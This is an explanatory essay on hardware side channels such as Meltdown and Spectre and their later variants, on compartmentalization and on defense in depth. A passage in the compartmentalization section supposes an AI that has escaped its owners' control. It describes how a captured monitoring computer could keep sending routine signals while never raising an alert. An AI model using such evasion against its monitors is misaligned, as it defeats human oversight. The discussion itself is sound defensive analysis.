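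Meltdown read up to 503 kilobytes per second with an error rate of 0.02%, fast enough to copy 8 gigabytes of memory in about four and a half hours. The team recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser. On a simulated low-cost hosting service, where customers share one kernel, they used one of their accounts to read data from another. They could not make the attack work on AMD or ARM processors, though they thought a faster version might. Communications of the ACM reports that some ARM designs do have the flaw, but apparently no AMD ones.

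Meltdown breaks a rule the chip is supposed to enforce, so engineers can fix it by making the chip enforce the rule in time. Lipp and colleagues suggested reserving the upper half of all addresses for the kernel, so that the processor could recognize a forbidden read from the address alone. They expected this to slow the processor very little.

In Spectre, the victim's code reads memory that it is allowed to read, so the permission check passes, as it should. The problem is that the processor runs the instruction at all. To prevent the attack, engineers would have to stop the processor from working ahead on a guess, or stop that work from having any measurable effect. Kocher and colleagues concluded that virtually any observable effect could leak secrets. If designers hid the traces in the cache, an attacker might time the multiplier or the memory bus instead. Spectre also worked on every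 type of processor the researchers tried, including AMD's and the ARM-based chips in phones.

### A defense built for something else

Software makers already had a good defense against Meltdown when they learned about it. A group at Graz University of Technology had proposed this defense, called KAISER, in 2017 to solve a different problem. Operating systems place the kernel at a random location each time the computer starts, so that attackers can't easily find what they need in it, but timing attacks had begun to reveal the location. KAISER prevents this by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from the address maps of ordinary programs.

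Some of the same people later helped write the Meltdown paper, which tested KAISER against the new attack. It worked, because a program cannot read an address that is not on its map, even speculatively. The paper calls this protection "inadvertent". Linux, Windows and Apple's OS X adopted versions of the idea, now known as *page-table isolation*.

Like the programmer who hashed the passwords, the Graz group removed an assumption. Their defense no longer relied on the processor to block forbidden reads, so it also stopped Meltdown, which got around that block. This was partly luck, because the group was trying to hide the kernel's location, not its contents. The defense did nothing against Spectre, which doesn't need the kernel to be mapped into the attacking program's memory.

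### What people knew before 2017

Computer scientists had known for decades that programs can leak information through the resources they share. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data on. Among the ways he listed that it might do so, the program could vary how much it computed relative to how much it read and wrote, which another program on the same machine could observe. This is a *covert channel*, a route that carries information although nobody designed it to.

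Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that one could try to give each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, but that people also have a sense of time outside the computer. According to course slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing covert channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". His conclusion also fairly describes the problem Spectre posed 43 years later.

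In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that timing could reveal cryptographic keys without the help of a disloyal program. Around 2005, researchers did the same with cache timing, and by 2007 others had worked out secret keys from the behavior of branch predictors. A paper posted in 2016 was titled "Your processor leaks information - and there's nothing you can do about it". The Spectre paper, by Kocher and colleagues, cites all of this work.

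Some warnings came even closer to Meltdown. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s about the danger of fetching information into the cache across privilege boundaries. In July 2017, the security researcher Anders Fogh published an attempt to read kernel memory from an ordinary program, but reported a negative result.

So a warning existed but, as Lipp and colleagues admit, chip makers and academics had accepted leaks through the cache in exchange for speed. They expected programmers of cryptographic software to work around the leaks. Mcilroy and colleagues are harsher about speculative execution, saying its fundamental design flaws "were overlooked by top minds for decades".

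### Several discoveries and seven months of secrecy

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old at Google's Project Zero, discovered both attacks in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018). He told Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June. Other people then found one or both of the attacks independently. When the Graz team warned Intel, the company said the team was the fourth to report the new kind of attack within a few months. Kocher, who had found Spectre separately, called this "a crazy coincidence" in a Wired article that Gruber (2018) quotes.

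It may have been less of a coincidence than it looks. The Graz team had noticed that other people were working remarkably hard to get KAISER into Linux, and concluded that large companies must be secretly fixing something much worse than a leak of the kernel's location.

A processor researcher offers another explanation in cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). Researchers in this field build on the same published work, so "the frontier looks very similar to everybody". If so, someone was likely to discover the attacks once enough people had read the papers on caches. An attacker who had read those papers could also have found the flaws, and might not have reported them to Intel.

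The companies kept the flaws secret until early January 2018, but not every defender had the full seven months to prepare. The head of a hosting company told All About Circuits that Google, Amazon and Intel had known since about June, while most others found out just after Christmas. Many vendors had no patches ready. Within a day or so of the announcement, programmers were posting demonstrations of attacks, including one that stole passwords as a user typed them.

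### The repairs and their cost

Page-table isolation slows a computer down because the processor has to switch to another address map whenever a program calls the kernel, and switch back afterwards. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) adds that copying data between program and kernel takes longer. A program that reads thousands of small files therefore slows down more than one that spends an hour on arithmetic.

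Defenses against Spectre include barriers, which are instructions that make the processor wait until it knows the result of a check. Intel recommended an existing instruction called LFENCE, although its official definition did not guarantee that it would stop speculation. After Intel's engineers read a draft of the Spectre paper, they said they would change the definition.

Mcilroy and colleagues put several defenses into V8 and measured them with Octane, a set of JavaScript speed tests.

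| Defense | How it works | Octane result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at every branch | The processor waits instead of guessing | 2.8 times slower |
| Retpoline | The program avoids jumps that an attacker could misdirect | 1.52 times slower |
| Conditional poisoning | After a wrong guess, the program reads only a harmless address | 19% slowdown |
| Array masking | An index outside the list becomes 0 | 10% slowdown |

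In array masking, the program computes a number that is 1 if `x` is a valid position in the list and 0 if not, then multiplies `x` by it. Even if the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it reads entry 0 instead of the secret. This protects list lookups but not the many other checks in a program.

The multiplication changes nothing in normal operation, so it looks like unnecessary work. One of the team's engineers improved the part of V8 that removes unnecessary work, and accidentally removed the defenses too.

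Manufacturers also sent out new *microcode*, the updatable instructions inside a processor. One Intel update stopped two threads on the same core from sharing predictions about jumps. The fixes were rushed, and TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines* reports that the first round slowed many chips significantly and left some computers unusable.

Kocher and colleagues expected that turning speculation off to prevent the attacks would slow processors significantly, and chip makers had few other ways to make up the loss. Clock rates had mostly stopped rising, according to slides from 2019 (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, *Spectre Attacks*).

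### Why software could not finish the job

Before Spectre, a web browser could safely keep a website's code in the same *process* (a running program with its own memory) as other people's data, because JavaScript code cannot specify an arbitrary memory address. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that this protection no longer keeps any data secret on current processors.

A program can see part of a chip's state, such as the values in its memory, but not the chip's full internal state. Many internal states correspond to the same visible state. For example, a number may or may not be in the cache, and the program gets the same number either way. But a cache is useful only because the chip fetches a number faster when it is there, so a program with a clock can tell whether it is. The leak comes from optimization in general, not from an error in one company's design.

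Making the clock less precise does not solve the problem. Suppose a cache miss takes an extra 100 nanoseconds and the clock ticks only every 0.1 milliseconds. A program can't detect one miss, but it can arrange for a thousand misses in a row if the secret bit is 1 and none if it is 0, which makes the difference a full tick. The team proved that a program can enlarge timing differences like this without limit, and used JavaScript with an imprecise clock to read over 10 bytes per second.

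"Spectre is here to stay" concludes that in most programming languages with a timer, an attacker can write a routine that reads everything in its own process. The researchers found a masking method they could prove correct, but only for wrong guesses about checks. Variant 4, the hardest version to stop, exploits a different guess. To save time, the processor may assume that a read doesn't depend on an unfinished write, and so use an outdated value. "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of," the researchers write. A partial defense would have required redesigning a large part of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with no guarantee that it covered everything.

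This argument rests more on experience than on a proof of impossibility. Good engineers with a strong motive found no complete software defense for the processors of 2019. They were confident enough in this conclusion to change Chrome, which now relies on separate processes to keep websites apart. The result also weakens mathematical proofs that a program keeps a secret, if those proofs leave out what the processor does speculatively.

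### New versions through 2026

Jattke's view that manufacturers can repair Spectre fits Meltdown better. Researchers have kept finding new *transient-execution attacks*, which use work the processor later discards. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) leaked data that the kernel had just written, through a part of the processor that earlier attacks had not used. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) cites SLAP, a 2025 attack on Apple's chips, which predict the address a program will read next.

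In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented an attack called TONTOU. Intel and AMD had both defended the kernel by clearing or isolating its branch predictions before the processor used them. Intel's method does this when a program enters the kernel, and AMD's does it just before each return instruction. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* explains that both methods depend on nothing hostile happening between this step and the processor's use of the prediction. On AMD chips that gap is two instructions long and usually lasts tens of nanoseconds.

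Linux lets any user set very precise timers, which interrupt the processor. Trujillo and Yan set many of them and waited for one to land in the gap, where handling the interrupt corrupted the predictions again. On an AMD Zen 2 computer with the default protections, they read about five bytes of kernel memory per second. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that they obtained the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, at around 18 minutes each. They have a complete exploit only for Zen 2. AMD released a patch. Intel paid the researchers a reward but plans no further defense, because it thinks real attacks depend on too many conditions.

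A second attack, Branch Target Reuse, followed on 29 September. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) attributes it to the research group VUSec. The attack targets software that writes new machine code while it runs, as browsers and the Linux kernel do. When such software deletes some code and puts new code in the same place, the processor may still hold predictions about the old code, which make it briefly jump to the wrong spot in the new code.

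The researchers saw this behavior on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, but built a full attack only for Linux on Intel. The attack recovered the hash of the administrator's password. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives its speed as about 8 bytes per second, while TechRadar reports over 5 kilobytes per second. Either speed would be enough to steal a password hash once the attacker knows where it is. Linux now clears the old predictions when it reuses this memory.

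Both 2026 attacks were surprises of the first degree. Defenders had known this class of attack for eight years and recognized the new ones at once. They had built defenses specifically against corrupted predictions, but those defenses had gaps.

A more lasting repair would begin with a rule about what a processor may reveal, which Kocher and colleagues asked for in 2018. Research on this continues. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) concerns formal statements of what a chip may leak. *SCHERI* (2026) aims to make speculation provably secure for programs whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. With such a rule, programmers could know which precautions are enough, whereas now they have to guess what the chip does.

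### Has anyone used them?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a real attack that used Spectre or Meltdown. As with Rowhammer, an attacker who can already run code on the victim's machine probably has easier options than a method that takes 18 minutes to give an even chance of getting a password hash.

But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none occurred than it was for Rowhammer. Spectre only reads data, while a Rowhammer attacker has to flip bits and may crash the machine by mistake. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* had already warned that a program that leaks confidential data generally gives no sign of it. A careful spy could have used Meltdown in 2016 without leaving a trace.

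### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

By 2017 the facts behind Spectre had been public for years. Processors run instructions early based on guesses, they leave data in the cache, and a program can work out what is in the cache by timing its memory accesses. But people missed that a processor can leak a secret while running instructions whose results it will discard.

Putting these facts together was harder than it looks in hindsight. A thousand published facts about processors make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, almost all of them useless. People decide which combinations to examine based on what they believe is safe. Nearly everyone believed that discarded work was safe, so few people examined combinations that involved it.

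Meltdown also depended on something outsiders could not look up: certain Intel chips use forbidden data before they finish checking the permission. Intel's designers presumably knew the order of these steps but did not see why it mattered. Fogh saw why it might matter, but he had to find out the order by experiment, and his experiment failed. The bounds-check version of Spectre required no such inside knowledge. Anyone who had asked whether a processor's wrong guess leaves a trace could have tested it on an ordinary laptop, so this attack was probably easier to foresee than Meltdown, though it has proved harder to repair.

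## Compartmentalization: limiting what one break-in can reach

Chrome's engineers couldn't stop Spectre from reading everything in a browser process, so they changed what each process contained. If a hostile website runs in a process that contains no one else's data, the attack still works but exposes little of value. This is *compartmentalization*, dividing a system so that control of one part does not give control of the others.

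### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection that are now standard. One of them, *least privilege*, is that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to do the job.

The first part of their paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but only a boarding agent can print the full list of passengers. An attacker might take over the reservation agent's account by guessing the password, bribing the agent or exploiting a flaw in the terminal that nobody has heard of. In each case he can cancel some bookings, but the account doesn't let him print the list.

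The airline decided in advance what the account could do, and that limit applies to anyone who controls the account. The airline did not have to predict how someone would gain control, so the method can work against attacks that nobody has thought of.

A related rule, *separation of privilege*, requires two keys for an important action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, an attacker who deceives one of them still can't open the box. Another rule, *least common mechanism*, is to minimize what users share, because every shared mechanism may carry information from one user to another.

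Saltzer and Schroeder had good reason to plan for break-ins, because testers had by then attacked many general-purpose systems and broken into all of them.

### Splitting a login program in two

OpenSSH is a program that lets people log in to a computer over the internet. Its early versions held the powers of the *superuser*, the account that can do anything on a Unix machine, throughout each connection. They needed these powers for only a few tasks, such as proving the machine's identity with a secret key, but a programming mistake anywhere in the program could let an outsider take control of the whole machine before logging in.

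Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the program:

1. When someone connects, a process called the monitor keeps the superuser's powers and starts a worker process that gives them up. The worker runs under an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty folder.
2. The worker handles everything that arrives over the network, so it is the part an attacker is most likely to capture.
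3. When the worker needs something privileged, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor has a list of the requests it may grant at each stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other.
4. Once the user has logged in, the monitor starts a new worker that has that user's ordinary rights and no more.

The secret key stays in the monitor. The worker can request a signature made with the key but can never read the key, so an attacker who takes control of the worker can't steal it.

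This design limited the damage from known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH and from others that nobody knew about when Provos and colleagues wrote it. It caused no noticeable slowdown, and OpenSSH later made it mandatory. The unknown flaws were ordinary programming errors, so they were surprises of the first degree. An attacker can still look for such errors in the monitor and the requests it accepts, but these are much smaller than the whole program and programmers can check them more carefully.

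### One process for each website

Around 2009, browser makers began to run web pages in *renderer* processes with few privileges. They wanted to stop a hostile page from installing malicious software on the user's computer, but didn't try to protect websites from one another. A page could embed another site's page, and both would run in the same process. Only the browser's checks within that process stopped a hostile page from reading, say, the webmail it had embedded.

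*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google's Chrome team gave each site its own process. If a page from a.com contains a frame from b.com, Chrome draws the two in separate processes, called renderers, and combines the results on the screen. A more privileged browser process keeps the cookies and saved passwords, and gives each renderer only those that belong to its site. The browser process does not rely on a renderer to identify its own site, since an attacker may control that renderer.

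Separate processes would achieve little if a hostile page could get another site's data just by requesting it. Web pages may load pictures and scripts from any site, so a page could request someone's bank statement as if it were a picture. The browser process therefore checks the response and withholds it from the renderer if it can confirm that the data is in one of three formats that sites often use for private information.

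The team designed Site Isolation to contain bugs in the renderer. They counted 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages, and Site Isolation limits the damage from such bugs. Researchers had proposed similar divisions years earlier, including in a 2011 article on a browser called OP2. So the idea predates Spectre, although Spectre's discovery made the work more urgent. Reis and colleagues call Spectre and Meltdown "unforeseen attacks" that their long-term investment also helped to mitigate.

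Their comparison of browser defenses covers seven kinds of transient-execution attack on data inside the attacker's own process. Site Isolation mitigates all seven, including Variant 4, against which Chrome's JavaScript engineers had found no defense. It moves the valuable data to another process instead of trying to interrupt the speculation or hide the traces in the cache. Once Site Isolation was running, Chrome restored the precise clocks it had taken away from web pages and removed the defenses that had slowed JavaScript down.

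The change took almost 450,000 lines of code. To measure its effect on performance, the team compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9% to 13%, because each process had less to do and used less memory. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Going back to an earlier page slowed more, by 28% in the quicker cases.

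The protection is incomplete because pictures and scripts from other sites still enter the renderer. Reports after the launch included 14 bugs that let an attacker steal cross-site images or other media. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* describes a narrower version for Android, which isolates only the sites that users log in to because phones have less memory to spare. Firefox began to adopt site isolation in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quotes a Mozilla engineer who calls separate processes "the only way" to provide the memory protection needed against Spectre-like attacks.

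Site Isolation is the best evidence so far that a defense can work against an attack its designers did not foresee. But Reis and colleagues say it is not sufficient, because it relies on the operating system and the processor to keep one process out of another's memory.

### A hundred machines in ten groups

Suppose a company has 100 machines, and an attacker who breaks into any one of them can reach all the others. The company divides them into ten groups of ten and blocks all traffic between groups. An ordinary break-in now exposes ten machines instead of 100.

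But all ten groups depend on whatever keeps them apart, which might be the program that blocks traffic between them or a single large computer that runs all 100 as virtual machines. If the attacker finds a flaw in this shared layer, he can reach all 100 machines again.

Let *q* be the chance that an attacker who breaks in also has a flaw in the shared layer. The average number of exposed machines is then

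10(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 10 + 90*q*.

If *q* is 10%, the average is 19. Putting every machine in its own group would lower the average to 10.9, but 10 of that comes from the shared layer, so finer division could hardly help any further. If the company mainly fears losing all 100 machines at once, going from ten groups to 100 doesn't help, because the chance that a single break-in does this is *q* either way.

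Rowhammer, Meltdown and Spectre were serious because they exploited the shared layer that keeps programs apart. Rowhammer can change the page tables, Meltdown got around the processor's permission checks, and Spectre leaks data through a shared cache.

This applies to Site Isolation too. Reis and colleagues leave it to processor and operating system makers to stop attacks on other processes and on the kernel. They argue that the attacks Site Isolation stops are the most practical ones, because an attacker has far more control over his own process than over someone else's. So Chrome moved the boundary between websites from a place where Spectre had made it nearly useless to one where Spectre had only weakened it.

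### OpenBSD stops sharing processor cores

One way to make the shared layer safer is to share less of it. Many processors can run two threads on one core at once, a feature Intel calls Hyper-Threading. The threads share the core's fastest cache and its record of recently used page-table entries. On 19 June 2018 the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system that puts security ahead of speed, turned this feature off by default on Intel processors.

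OpenBSD's developers disabled Intel's hyperthreading because they strongly suspected that sharing a core would make several Spectre-like flaws exploitable, according to their note on the change, copied in *OpenBSD disables Intel's hyperthreading due to security concern*. They wrote that programs that don't trust each other should not run on the same core. They could have let only programs that trust each other share one, but turning hyperthreading off was simpler than making difficult changes to the part of the system that decides what runs where.

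Much of the public evidence for the decision came later. Six days after the change, bit-tech's *Researchers warn of TLBleed Hyper-Threading vuln* (2018) reported that the first public details had appeared of TLBleed, an attack that steals keys from the other thread on a core. Foreshadow, an attack that reads secrets from the shared cache, followed on 14 August. isopenbsdsecu.re's *L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), aka Foreshadow*, a page on a site that critically examines OpenBSD's security, calls turning off Hyper-Threading the most efficient defense against Foreshadow attacks by ordinary programs.

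A family of attacks called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), which includes Fallout, appeared later. In slides with the heading "OpenBSD was right", the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman says that the precaution automatically prevented almost all of the MDS problems.

The OpenBSD developers acted because TLBleed's discoverers had privately shown them the attack, according to VUSec's *TLBleed in the news* (2018). The general danger was already known. Guninski's *Intel hyper-threading security issues* (2018) pointed to a May 2005 warning from FreeBSD, a related operating system, that one thread could monitor another on processors with Hyper-Threading. FreeBSD's solution was to turn the feature off.

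But the developers did more than block TLBleed. OpenBSD's note was about Spectre-like flaws, and VUSec, the group that found TLBleed, says it is not a Spectre-like attack. The developers took TLBleed as a sign that the shared parts of a core were dangerous in general, and stopped sharing them. Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, complained that these parts "lack security differentiators", meaning they don't track which program each piece of data belongs to. OSNews also quotes his prediction that more hardware flaws would come to light and that Hyper-Threading would make most of them worse, although he couldn't say what those flaws would be.

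This precaution deprived OpenBSD's users of a feature that makes some programs faster, although the developers thought the feature probably slowed down most work on machines with more than two cores. The same precaution would be much more expensive for a cloud company that sells computing time by the thread.

### Air gaps and Stuxnet

When machines share no processor, memory or network, an attacker has far fewer ways to get from one to another. The strictest form of this separation is an *air gap*, which keeps a machine or group of machines disconnected from every outside network. Some military networks have air gaps, as do some plants whose controllers could do physical damage.

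Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as compartments between which "no flow of information or control is possible". They add that, as far as sharing is concerned, an isolated user might as well have a private computer. Few organizations can keep a machine that isolated. A factory's engineers, for example, have to load new instructions onto its controllers and collect measurements from them. Without a network, they carry the files on a laptop or a USB stick.

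The best-known crossing of an air gap used this route. Stuxnet, a self-spreading program discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, where the control systems were not connected to the internet. It could travel on USB sticks, and it exploited a zero-day in the way Windows displayed shortcut icons, so opening the stick's folder was enough to infect a computer. Once inside, it did not need to contact its makers, because they had already programmed it to recognize the controllers they were after and change the speed of the centrifuges.

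The attack used a Windows flaw that was new to defenders, but it got in on storage devices, which everyone at the plant could see people carrying inside. An air gap replaces the problem of securing a network with that of controlling what people bring through the door, which is easier in some ways but still has to be solved.

Researchers have also shown in laboratories that isolated computers can leak data without a storage device, for example through radio waves, sound or light. These methods usually require malicious software already on the isolated machine, so they are more useful for getting secrets out than for getting an attack in. They also usually require a nearby receiver, so guards who keep strangers and their equipment at a distance make them much harder to use.

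### What the attacker can control

Engineers who build machines for satellites or industrial plants sometimes object that all this makes security sound more hopeless than it is. They say we should ask what an attacker can control in any system, because cleverness doesn't help an attacker who can't control anything.

They would build a critical machine to do one job. Its program sits in memory that the machine cannot rewrite, and it has no browser, no user accounts and no way to run code from outside. It accepts only short messages in a fixed format from senders with the right cryptographic key. Separate network equipment discards everything else and limits how fast messages can arrive. Guards keep strangers away from the hardware, because these engineers assume that anyone who can touch a machine can take it over.

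Suppose such a controller accepts eight commands, each with a number from 0 to 255. That makes 8 × 256 = 2,048 possible messages, which the engineers can try in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program has far too many possible inputs for that. The controller's test is complete only if its response to each message doesn't depend on earlier ones. If the response also depends on the previous message, there are about 4.2 million pairs to try, and if it depends on the previous three, about 18 trillion sequences of four.

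This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on the attacker being human. The controller is as narrow a domain as tic-tac-toe on paper, within its rules. But the people who write its program, make its chips and hold its keys are outside those rules, and an attacker who can't send the controller a harmful message might still influence one of them.

More seriously, most useful systems can't be limited this way. A browser has to run code written by strangers because web pages contain it, and a mail program has to open whatever people send. A system that watches internet traffic for signs of an AI that has escaped its owners' control has the same problem. The AI writes some of the traffic, so the system has to read messages from the attacker it is looking for. It also needs frequent updates, and an attacker could use any of them to break in.

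An engineer can respond by dividing this system too. Many computers read the traffic, and each can contact a central supervisor only through a small separate device. The device sends alerts in a fixed format, with fields for the traffic's source address and the reason for suspicion. An attacker who captures a reading computer can put false information in those fields but cannot send the supervisor anything else. The reading computers also send regular signals so that the supervisor can detect if one crashes. A person checks each alert before anyone acts on it.

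This would probably protect the supervisor, but the captured computer could no longer be relied on to do its job, which was to notice the AI. The attacker can keep sending the regular signals and never raise an alert, which looks to the supervisor like a quiet day. Compartments limit what else an attacker gets when he captures a part, but he still gets that part, and some parts matter a great deal by themselves.

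### The paths between compartments

To divide a system well, a designer needs to know every way its parts can affect one another, but not how an attacker will capture one of them. The builder of the fortress with twelve keys overlooked the timing of the messages, and most operating system designers overlooked the processor's record of past guesses.

A secure system has to prevent *all* unauthorized use, and Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that to prove it does, "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated". Compartments make this easier, because the designer can concentrate on the boundaries and worry less about what happens inside each compartment. But the designer still has to assume that no unknown path links one compartment to another. If the company with 100 machines is wrong about that, an attacker who finds the path may be able to reach all ten groups.

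## Defense in depth: when extra layers help and when they fail together

A designer who can't rule out an unknown path between compartments can at least put several defenses on the known paths, so that one failure doesn't let an attacker through. This is called *defense in depth*. The extra defenses help less if they tend to fail at the same time.

### Five layers and one blind spot

Suppose a company screens incoming files with five defenses, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Building five mediocre defenses is much easier than building a single defense that good.

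But suppose all five work by comparing files with attacks that people have seen before, and 2% of attacks belong to a class nobody has described. Every layer misses all of those. If each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, it must miss about 8.16% of the ordinary ones, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816 ≈ 0.10. The five layers together then miss

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816^5 ≈ 0.020004,

or about 2% of attacks. That is 2,000 times as many as the first calculation promised, and the company would not find out by testing the layers one at a time, because each has the same 10% miss rate as before. A sixth layer of the same kind would lower the total from 2.0004% to 2.00003%.

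Five layers are still five times better than one, which helps against ordinary criminals. But these percentages only hold if attacks arrive at random. An attacker who knows about the undescribed class will use only attacks from that class and get through every time.

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event or flaw defeats several defenses at once. Error-correcting memory relies on bit flips being rare and independent, so that their probabilities multiply and several flips in the same word are very unlikely. Rowhammer attackers defeated it by making flips common.

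### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Common-cause failures can come from things that defenses visibly share, such as a supplier or a power cable. In the 1980s, software researchers found a less visible source, which is harder to avoid.

Engineers have long protected hardware by installing spares, which works well because parts tend to wear out at different times. *N-version programming* applies the idea to software. Several teams separately write a program to do the same job, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. With only two versions, a disagreement can still trigger a safe response. Swedish railways ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed.

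Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, worked out why separate teams don't guarantee separate failures. For each possible input, let *θ* be the share of all programs, written by all the programmers who might do the job, that would fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is *θ*^2. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

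P(both fail) = average of *θ*^2 = (average of *θ*)^2 + variance of *θ*.

Simple multiplication gives only the squared average and leaves out the variance, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So programmers who have never met or read the same textbook can still make errors on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

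The formula also works for two of the company's layers. Here *θ* is 1 for 2% of attacks and 0.0816 for the rest, so its variance is about 0.0165. Together, the two layers miss about 0.01 + 0.0165, or 2.65%, of attacks, instead of the 1% they would miss if they failed independently.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the hardest inputs, which occur once in 100,000 runs, cause 10% of programs to fail. An average program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Taking a majority vote among five programs makes failure about 100 times rarer, but it would be more than 100,000 times rarer if the programs failed independently. A designer would need 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion runs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee invented these figures because nobody had measured how difficulty varies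 in real software.

Voting can also backfire. If 60% of programs fail on some inputs, adding programs makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely. A layered defense doesn't have this problem, because any one layer can stop an attack on its own.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for a flight computer but too optimistic for a computer under attack. In their example, an attacker who could choose from the hardest inputs would raise the failure rate of the five-program system from about 2 in a million to nearly 9 in a thousand. With copies of the programs, the attacker could search for an input on which three of them definitely fail.

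### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

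Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect only about 127 such tests, given their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

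Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in pure mathematics, but a computer rounds its numbers, which changed the answer in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. The shared faults that the researchers examined turned up at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

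The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some critics of making inaccurate statements about it. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. As evidence from practice, they cited a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe.

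In the lecture slides *Risks of Computers*, Bellovin (2018) mentions that teams can also share errors because the specification is sometimes wrong. Every team can then implement it perfectly and build the same flaw.

More testing helps only to a limited extent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when they must be extremely rare. The company with five layers would need to try about 300,000 representative attacks, with none getting through, to be 95% confident that the layers together miss fewer than 1 in 100,000. Even then, the sample couldn't include a class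 of attack that nobody has described.

The old objection to N-version programming was that five versions cost about five times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if the same model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

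### Backups that crash too, and backups that cause trouble

A backup may receive the same input that made the original fail. In January 1990, an AT&T telephone switch went out of service, recovered, and sent neighboring switches a message that it was back. The message triggered a bug in those switches that made the processor crash if two calls arrived within a hundredth of a second. Each switch had a backup processor, but two calls in quick succession crashed that as well. When the switches restarted, they sent out the same kind of message, which spread the failure further. Bellovin traces the failure to one misplaced statement in the code.

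During the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, a server that should have warned the operators failed, and the system correctly switched to a backup. The alarm program then moved its data to the backup server and crashed it too.

Extra parts also introduce new faults. The Space Shuttle had four identical computers in case one broke, and a fifth that ran different software in case the other four shared a bug. The fifth had to synchronize with the others, but a change to a startup routine had introduced a timing error with a 1-in-67 chance of preventing this. The computers failed to synchronize on the day of the first launch, and NASA had to call it off.

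This doesn't mean that NASA should have left out the backup. A postponed launch is a small price if the fifth computer might one day save the crew. The redundancy among the other four had also already proved useful. During an early drop test of the shuttle *Enterprise*, vibration broke a solder joint in one computer, and the remaining three carried on. (Bellovin wonders whether vibration could have broken them too.)

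In security, though, an attacker can look for faults in a new layer and exploit them. A scanner that opens every incoming file is one more program to attack, often one with considerable privileges. The company's sixth layer would stop only about three extra attacks in every million. If its own bugs let in more than that, the company would be safer without it.

### Two clouds and a seven-year-old flaw

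In *Rain* (2025), Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested whether Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that reads secrets from a processor's fastest cache, was still dangerous. They tried the same attack on Google and Amazon, which had different defenses but were both still renting out machines with affected processors. The attack got much further at one than at the other.

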